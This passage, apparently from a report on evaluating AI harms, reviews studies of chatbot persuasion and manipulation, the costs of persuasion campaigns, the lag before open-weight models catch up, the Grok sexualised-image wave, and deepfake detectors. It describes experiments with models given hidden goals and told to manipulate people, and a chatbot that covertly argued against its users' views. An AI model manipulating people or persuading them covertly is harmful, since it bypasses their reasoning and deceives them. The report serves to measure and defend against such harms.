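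Limiting the AI's speed and reply length worked better. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This result passes an equivalence test with limits of two points, so the AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive under these conditions.

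The AI's lead may therefore not carry over to a phone call, where nobody can deliver 294 words in a second. The set-up also handicapped the humans a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

Most of the effect had also worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

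### Why general capability is a poor guide

To forecast persuasiveness, an evaluator needs to know what makes a model persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest source of evidence, from experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers again measured shifts in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

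Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. This relationship held among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but it was too weak to detect among models that companies had trained for conversation using their own methods.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more than computing power. AISI's *How do AI models persuade* reports a difference of 3.50 points in persuasiveness between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size. That is more than the researchers' estimate for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

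The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade a person most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of two freely available models by an average of 2.32 points. One model was small enough to run on a laptop, and its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

Models were also more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Their average effect was then 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Giving them information about the individual added only 0.43 points, despite widespread worry about personalised persuasion. Instructions based on deep canvassing, a method built on listening and sharing experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. This suggests that the canvassing-style advice in the 2025 comparison with advertisements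 may have made the chatbots less persuasive.

In these experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them produce more checkable claims. Likewise, in the comparison with debaters, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one made 12. The changes that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, though, because telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more convincing.

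Newer models complicate this explanation. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the instruction to use information cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. Opinions changed more in conversations that urged people to take some action, but not in those with more sources and numbers. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only with the instruction that had worked best in 2025 would have missed nearly half of its effect.

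Forecasts of AI persuasion based on computing power could be badly wrong. Persuasion rises by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so gaining the 4.6 points by which AI beat the debaters would take almost 800 times as much. A forecaster relying on that trend might have expected to wait years, but post-training had already produced most of such a gain in seven months.

General test scores are not a much better guide to persuasiveness. xAI's Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, which was about double the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier. Yet it was generally the least persuasive model in the 2026 study. More capable models may well be more persuasive on average, but evaluators need to measure persuasion directly. They should repeat the test when a company updates a model without changing its size, try several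 kinds of instruction, and include small public models trained to persuade.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Even a direct measure of opinions may miss harm that depends on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and gave a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

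The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But the first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and instruction, so its correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

The contrast between individual methods is more convincing. Focusing on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get petition signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An evaluator worried about turnout or protest should therefore test AI on sympathisers as well as opponents.

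The fourth experiment in the Oxford and AISI study used donations as another measure of action. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat on another topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

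However, the canvassers communicated by typing, whereas canvassing usually happens face to face. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants donated.

### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Most of these experiments measure persuasion of any kind, including honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example with false promises or invented urgency. Google DeepMind, whose safety framework already covers manipulation, tested AI manipulation on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often the model Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people and how often it changed their beliefs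 or actions.

Participants considered a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of food supplements. One group talked to a version of the model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a version with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments. The policies were real, but the researchers had made up the investment funds and the supplements.

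In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the first version was no better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Both versions beat the cards on most measures. Explicit instructions to manipulate did help in some other cases, strengthening people's existing investment preferences and reversing their preferences about supplements.

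Among the tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. These correlations may not show the tactics' effects, because the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to another.

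A count of manipulative replies therefore can't locate a harm threshold. The count is still useful because trying to bypass somebody's reasoning is objectionable even when it fails, and a company can count attempts before it releases a model. But training a model to drop the manipulative phrases might leave its influence on people unchanged. The study also compared AI with cards, so it can't show whether AI manipulates better than a human would.

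### What it costs to change one mind

The best-known figures for the second threshold come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who estimated that persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote with AI and $100 with advertising. They used the effect that remained about a month after exposure, roughly 5 percentage points for both.

To find out what each AI conversation would cost, they tried recruiting people. A $199.74 advertisement on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including about five cents to run the model. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, a conversation would cost $2.39. Dividing each figure by 0.05 gives $74, $53 and $48.

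For advertising, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 showings of a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip, or five cents per showing. They assumed that an ad has only 1% as much effect in ordinary life as in a survey, where participants have to watch it. This reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so the cost is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100 per person persuaded.

Chen and colleagues made no such reduction for the chatbot. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a person who types replies is clearly paying attention. But 1% was the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave, and the median was 14%. At 14%, advertising costs about $7 per vote and is far cheaper than AI. They chose the low figure because campaign effects are often tiny and experts tend to overestimate them. They also acknowledge that people on Prolific may be easier to persuade or more willing to talk than most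 Americans.

The last column of the table is a rough update using the 2026 results on college fees, 20.3 points for AI and 13.5 for the advertisement. It assumes that both effects faded as they did in 2025, when about 5 of the original 13 points remained. It keeps the 2025 prices, so it is an illustration and not a current estimate.

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Cost per person persuaded, 2025 effects | Cost per person persuaded, later effects |
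|---|---|---|---|
| AI chat, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $47 |
| AI chat, through a Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | $34 |
| AI chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $31 |
| YouTube advertisement with 1% of its survey effect | $0.05 | $100 | $96 |
| YouTube advertisement with 14% of its survey effect | $0.05 | $7 | $7 |

More persuasive models cut the cost of AI persuasion by about a third, but the assumption about advertising matters far more. With the later effects, the advertisement becomes the cheapest method if it keeps just over 3% of its survey effect. Nobody can say with confidence whether AI persuasion now costs as little as advertising until field experiments measure both in ordinary life.

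AI persuasion would cost roughly $80 to $123 if the vote came five to ten months after the conversation and only about 15% of the effect remained, as in the follow-up to the debater experiments. All of these figures count a changed answer about college fees as a vote, which overstates what a campaign would get for its money.

Cheaper AI would hardly reduce the cost. Running the model accounts for five cents of the $3.68, so a free model would lower the 2025 estimate from $74 to about $73. Nearly all the money is spent on finding someone willing to talk. A campaign might do better to have AI write advertisements, which cost little to show and don't need a reply. In the 19-model experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message, but in the 2025 estimate a conversation cost about 50 to 70 times as much as showing an advertisement.

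AI probably became cheaper than human persuaders some time ago. The ordinary online workers earned £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation with one costs £2.80 in wages, and they were much less persuasive than the AI. Finding a listener costs the same for both, so a campaign that already pays people to type messages to voters could save most of their wages by switching to AI.

### Reaching enough people

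Exposure also limits how far a campaign can grow. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has focused too much on how strongly a message affects each person and too little on how many people see it.

The figures from Chen and colleagues show that the main limit on a chatbot campaign is people's willingness to talk, rather than money. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of all American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes. At the trial's prices, this would cost only about $4 million.

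A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to influence its existing users by changing the chatbot's instructions, without recruiting anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

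Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

Exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and new features steered them towards economic topics. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If everybody had heard it, the effect would have been about 0.068, twice as large but still only a fifth of the open conversation's.

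The remaining fivefold difference comes from acceptance. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open conversation, and many people had heard it weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14, though that comparison is less reliable because the researchers couldn't assign the timing at random.

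Users were also slightly more likely than the ordinary group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would persuade more people, but it would also be more likely to lose customers or be caught by outsiders who compare the chatbot's answers over time.

Growing use of chatbots changes this calculation because people bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise reports that people mostly use Claude to get information, not recommendations, and seek more information near elections.

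Even these small shares may add up to many conversations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that 4.3% of American adults, or about 11 million people, used Claude in a given week in spring 2026. If each had ten conversations a week, a figure invented for illustration, roughly 570,000 of those conversations would be about elections. Two weeks of ordinary use would then supply enough of them to match the effect of showing the Meta advertisement to half the country, and Anthropic would pay nothing extra to recruit the users.

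An evaluator can track how many conversations touch on an issue each week by multiplying the number of users, their average number of conversations per week and the share of those conversations that touch on the issue. The effect of each conversation is harder to estimate. Velez and colleagues tested passing remarks to people who were mostly asking about something else, while the survey experiments tested long arguments with people who were paid to listen. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain the candidates is somewhere between these two cases, and people who raise politics often have the views that are hardest to change. A field experiment on conversations that voters start themselves would show whether growing use is bringing the third threshold closer.

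## Measuring how soon everyone has the capability and whether defences come first

Society can move closer to a persuasion threshold as more people use chatbots, even if the chatbots stop improving. Misuse can grow similarly, because an AI capability may exist for years and do little harm until it is widely available.

Suppose 100,000 people would misuse an AI tool if it took no effort. Only 10% of them own a computer that can run it, 5% of those know how to install it, and 20% of those have the patience to get a usable result. That leaves 100 people. If everybody's computer could run the tool, there would be 1,000. If somebody then put it behind a button in a popular app, people would no longer need the skill to install it or the patience to get a result, and the number would reach 100,000 even though the AI had not improved.

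### Breaking access into parts

Evaluators can't measure access as a single quantity, but they can measure the things that limit it.

| Part of access | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Price | Cost of one usable result, including failed attempts |
| Hardware | Price of the cheapest machine that produces a result in reasonable time |
| Skill | Share of untrained volunteers who succeed within an hour |
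| Open weights | Date when anyone could first download a model with the capability |
| Refusals | Share of forbidden test requests that the system turns down |
| Clicks | Number of steps from opening a common app to a finished result |

The measurements should specify the kind of user. A lower price may be enough to give a professional criminal the capability, while a teenager with a free account may only need it to take fewer steps.

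Some of these parts change together. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download and run it, which often makes the capability cheaper too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. On hacking tests that both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

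Publishing the weights also weakens refusals, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away and the developer can't monitor users. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly hindered them. The owner of a closed model has more control, but a low refusal rate is informative only if the test requests break the owner's rules. When Shykula and colleagues made the DF26 videos, four commercial generators rejected six of 800 requests, but all the requests were for harmless clips of people talking.

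### Measuring the access lag

The access lag is the time between the first model with a capability and the first cheap or open model with it. To measure it, an evaluator picks a test and a passing score, then finds when any model first reached that score and when an accessible model first did. The evaluator must also define "accessible" as exactly as the score, for example as "downloadable" or "under ten cents per result".

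*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability, using an index that combines many tests. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the lag was 175 days.

By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi had risen to 93 days. That figure is the age of the best open-weight performance, so it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The lag at release is a different quantity, and it is more useful for planning because it is the time defenders had.

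Even the lag at release leaves out models that no open model has matched yet. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index and Kimi 337, so the newer Claude's lag was still unknown. An average lag that ignores such cases will tend to be too short, just as a hospital would underestimate its patients' stays if it counted only those who had already gone home.

The lag also varies by ability. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

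The evidence doesn't yet show a steady trend in how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But it warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that the best open model in AISI's tests was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag near the top of AISI's mid-2026 range for a newer open model.

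The estimated lag between closed and open models depends on how a match is defined. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better. This rule is lenient because a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two models are equal, just as it doesn't prove that real and fake clips are. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

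Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, whose developers seem more inclined to tune them to those tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. For a serious harm, it usually makes sense to plan for the shorter lag, because a late defence may be useless, while having one ready a few months early wastes some money.

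A downloadable model may still need a data centre to run it, so the lag until it runs at home is longer. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year. If that trend holds, and a home computer can run a model with 30 billion parameters, then

years until the capability runs at home = log₁₀(parameters needed today ÷ 30 billion)

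On this trend, a capability that needs 100 billion parameters today would reach home computers in about six months, and one that needs a trillion in about a year and a half. The trend is based on scores from fairly easy tests, so it may not hold for harder abilities. But it roughly agrees with Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

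Many kinds of misuse don't need the best models. Puri estimated the computing power behind a set of past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, and found that ten older data-centre chips, costing thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of them. This assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, which Puri concedes is not fully proven.

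For some capabilities the lag may be close to zero. The DF26 generator whose output people found hardest to spot, LTX 2.3, was an open model. But the study didn't test the commercial generators' image-to-video modes, so one of them may have reached that level earlier.

### Comparing the lag with adaptation time

Adaptation time is how long defenders, institutions and the public need to put a working response in place. Harm is likely to jump if the access lag is shorter than the adaptation time, because many people then get the capability while the old defences are still in use. If both periods start when the first capable model appears,

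exposed period = adaptation time − access lag

Suppose a closed model released on 1 January can break into the kind of computer network many hospitals use. Testers take a month to report this, hospitals take two months to find the money, and replacing the vulnerable equipment takes nine more, so the adaptation time is 12 months. If the access lag is seven months, the upper end of AISI's range, an open model can do the same by 1 August and the hospitals are exposed for five months. If the lag is four months, they are exposed for eight.

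Suppose also that criminals take up the open model gradually, with one successful attack in the first month, two in the second, and so on until the defences are ready. The hospitals would suffer 15 attacks if they were exposed for five months and 36 if they were exposed for eight. Finishing the defences three months sooner would cut these totals to 3 and 15. If the hospitals do nothing until the open model appears, they are exposed for the full 12 months and suffer 78 attacks.

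A single figure for adaptation time can mislead, because half of hospitals may be ready long before the last few, and attackers can look for the ones that aren't. A better measure is the time until a stated share, such as 90%, have a working defence. Past cases are the best guide to how long this takes. Evaluators should count from the first credible warning, because the months before anybody acts are often a large part of the total.

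The rule applies only if access is what limits the harm, rather than a later step such as moving stolen money.

### The adaptation buffer

Policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

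Toner points to two opposite trends in cost. Training the best current model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that do it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. If the danger lies at a fixed level, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, controls have to cover more people and cheaper machines every year. Toner expects permanent controls to be ineffective and a threat to freedom, and would rather use the time before the capability spreads to prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a similar shift of effort, towards reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

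Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of models with a new dangerous capability. Evaluators can also forecast such capabilities earlier so that defenders can start sooner, though this helps only if someone acts on the forecast.

The main objection is that the buffer may be too short for defenders to do the work they need to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the complaint that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Toner accepts much of this and adds that defenders would have no buffer if a new technique suddenly improved models already in public use.

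Preparing defences can also help attackers. When developers publish a repair for a security flaw, they reveal where the flaw was, and users stay exposed until the update reaches them. Epoch AI reports that for six releases of the Firefox browser, an open-weight model turned published repairs into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. In such cases, the relevant delay is between publishing a repair and delivering it, which may be days.

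This objection seems strong for defences that require replacing equipment, and weaker for those that a few companies can switch on centrally. It isn't an argument for permanent controls, which are subject to the same falling costs. But it does mean that evaluators should compare the two periods for each defence rather than assume that a buffer of a few months is useful.

### Sexualised deepfakes

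Sexualised deepfakes show how a capability can exist for years before spreading within days. The "nudification" app DeepNude dates from 2019 and altered photographs to make people look undressed. According to Puri, it used a small model that ran on ordinary hardware, and copies of it still circulate. By 2023, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals. The harm was serious, but people had to look for an app or a specialised site to take part.

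Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, removed that obstacle. Its image editing became far more popular at the turn of 2026. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many. At least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, probably showed women in a sexualised way, which is about 200,000 a day.

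Other counts are broadly consistent with this one. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and 1 January. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period as sexualised, including images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's extrapolated total as 3,002,712 sexualised images.

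The group estimated a total of about 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in the sample. With so few cases, chance alone makes any total from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. For the larger totals, the definition matters more than chance. The group included pictures of people in swimwear and did not consider whether the person had agreed, so all of these totals count images rather than victims.

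The technology had been available for months before the wave. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would already undress women in images posted publicly on X. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, links the surge in complaints to an "edit image" button that X added in late December. Conger and colleagues point to 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company owns X, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The button and the publicity came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the surge.

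Greater realism is an unlikely cause. Grok's own account posted the images, so viewers could see that they were AI-made, and the humiliation didn't depend on anyone believing the images were real. The head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate said earlier tools had never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

The end of the wave is better evidence. On 8 January, X restricted the account's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Grok could still make images as realistic as before, but fewer people could use it to make them.

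This looks reversible by the tests for a tipping point, since harm fell when access did. But the figures cover only what Grok posted publicly. Conger and colleagues note that people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website, so some of the activity may have moved there. Past harm also persisted, since 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

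The episode shows how long some adaptations took. X restricted the tool eight days after Musk's post, although the problem had been foreseeable for seven months. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, was still warning companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. The EU's ban on AI nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), 11 months after the wave began and more than six years after DeepNude.

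The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they offer a system in the EU, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

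On this wording, a fake picture of an adult in a bikini may fall outside the ban, so the totals for Grok are a poor baseline for judging whether the ban works. An evaluator would need to count only the prohibited images, before and after 2 December, and compare the EU with places that have no similar ban. Recording how many steps it takes to find a working app would also help. The ban can't delete the copies of DeepNude that people already have, but it could make such tools harder for casual users to find.

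Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has, since an existing law already required large platforms to deal with such risks. If enforcement is the slow part, the adaptation time lasts until companies comply, even if the law applies earlier.

### Automated detectors

Where fakes do harm by deceiving people, software might catch fakes that people miss. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on the DF26 videos and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

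All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on a newer collection of face manipulations. On DF26, whose fakes are entirely AI-generated, they scored between 44.0% and 69.7%, with six of the nine below 57%. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, as before, 69.7% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.73, close to the human volunteers' 0.77.

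Some detectors did much worse than guessing on particular generators. One scored 13.6% on Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the real clip as more suspicious than the fake. But several scored about 80% to 84% on the LTX image-to-video clips that people could hardly distinguish from real ones. The detectors were evidently using traces that people can't see, so human results don't reliably predict what detectors will miss.

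Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on official-statement videos from one newer generator, the image-to-video version of HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene.

| Generator | AUROC with old training | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 66.5% | 96.8% |
| Veo 3.1 | 76.6% | 95.6% |
| Wan 2.6 | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 71.0% | 69.9% |
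| HunyuanVideo 1.5, image-to-video | 68.5% | 83.2% |
| Wan 2.2, image-to-video | 69.1% | 65.8% |
| LTX 2.3, image-to-video | 86.5% | 67.0% |

Retraining worked very well on three commercial generators that the detector had never been trained on, which suggests that old training data caused much of the failure. It didn't improve results on Kling, and it made the detector worse on the LTX clips, where people most needed help. The average over all ten combinations of generator and method still rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, so reporting only the average would have hidden both problems.

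The choice of training generator also mattered. Retraining on Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged, and retraining on LTX lowered it to 72.3%. Defenders couldn't have known in advance which generator would help, so a sensible precaution is to train on several generators and test on others.

These differences grow when a detector has to avoid false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption, a platform whose detector wrongly flags 1% of real clips would catch about 60% of fakes at Grok's new score and about 6% at Kling's.

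However, detectors can sometimes be ready before the threat. HunyuanVideo 1.5 came out in November 2025, before the three commercial generators that the retrained detector recognised well. If defenders had retrained on it immediately, they might have had a working detector when those generators appeared, but they would have had to start again for Kling, which followed in February 2026.

### Call-backs, payment delays and labels

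Some defences, such as a family's code word or a call-back check, don't require anyone to recognise a fake. In a call-back check, an employee who receives a payment request rings the supposed sender on a number already on file. The check works only if employees actually make the call. A company can measure its effect by running a drill in which some teams use the check and others follow their usual procedure, then comparing how many simulated fraudulent payments each group approves. The drill should include urgent requests from senior managers, because staff are most tempted to skip the call for those.

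A payment delay works if victims realise they have been defrauded and tell the bank before the money leaves. Banks can estimate its effect from the time between each payment and the victim's report. If 30% of victims report the fraud within an hour and 60% within a day (invented figures), extending the delay from an hour to a day would double the share of frauds that the bank can stop. The bank also has to count the genuine payments it holds up. Criminals may respond by keeping victims on the phone or telling them to stay silent, so the bank needs to check its estimate after the delay begins.

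Provenance labels record where a file came from. Jarovsky notes that since 2 December 2026, providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August must mark their output as AI-made in a form that machines can read. The share of fakes that such marks expose is

share marked × share whose mark survives copying and uploading × share that someone checks

If these shares are 70%, 50% and 40%, the marks expose 14% of fakes. The first share will probably be lowest among people who intend harm, because they can choose an open model and remove the code that adds the mark. An evaluator should therefore measure the shares on fakes from real fraud and abuse cases rather than on a general sample of AI images. The evaluator should also test whether people trust unmarked fakes more once they are used to seeing labels, since that could cancel some of the benefit.

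## Estimating when the threshold will be crossed

Defences take months or years to prepare, so defenders must estimate when they will need them. To do this, an evaluator chooses a continuous measure close to the harm, fits a trend to it and expresses the threshold as a range. The estimate should be a distribution of dates, because a single date hides the large uncertainty in each input.

### From a distance to a date

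If a measure rises by about the same amount every year, the time left is

t = (threshold − current level) ÷ yearly gain

Suppose AI scores 60 out of 100 on some test, the harm starts growing quickly at 80, and scores rise by 10 a year. The threshold is then two years away. If the threshold could be anywhere from 75 to 85, the estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 years. If the current score could be anywhere from 57 to 63, the estimate ranges from 1.7 to 2.3 years. If the yearly gain could be anywhere from 7 to 14, it ranges from 1.4 to 2.9 years. If all three are uncertain at once, the threshold could be anywhere from ten months to four years away.

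Costs usually fall by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so for them it makes more sense to count halvings:

t = halving time × log₂(current cost ÷ threshold cost)

A cost of $40 that halves every year takes three years to reach $5.

Errors in estimating AI's current level matter more than errors in estimating its speed of improvement when the threshold is near, and less when it is far away. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move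 the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so for any threshold less than 12 doublings away, that error would shift the estimated date more than a 10% error in the doubling time would.

### A measure close to the harm

A smooth, precise measure can still be too loosely connected to a harm to predict when the harm will happen. One example is pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared measure of progress for AI companies. It describes how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the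 right word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. That stage can make a large difference to what a model can do. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. An evaluator tracking only loss would have expected the two to be about equally useful to a criminal.

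Test scores are usually closer to the harm, but they can mislead too. METR reported in its research *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written software changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. For the cloned-voice scam, the cost of a completed call is a better measure than a general test score or a rating of voice quality, because it relates most closely to the scammer's decision.

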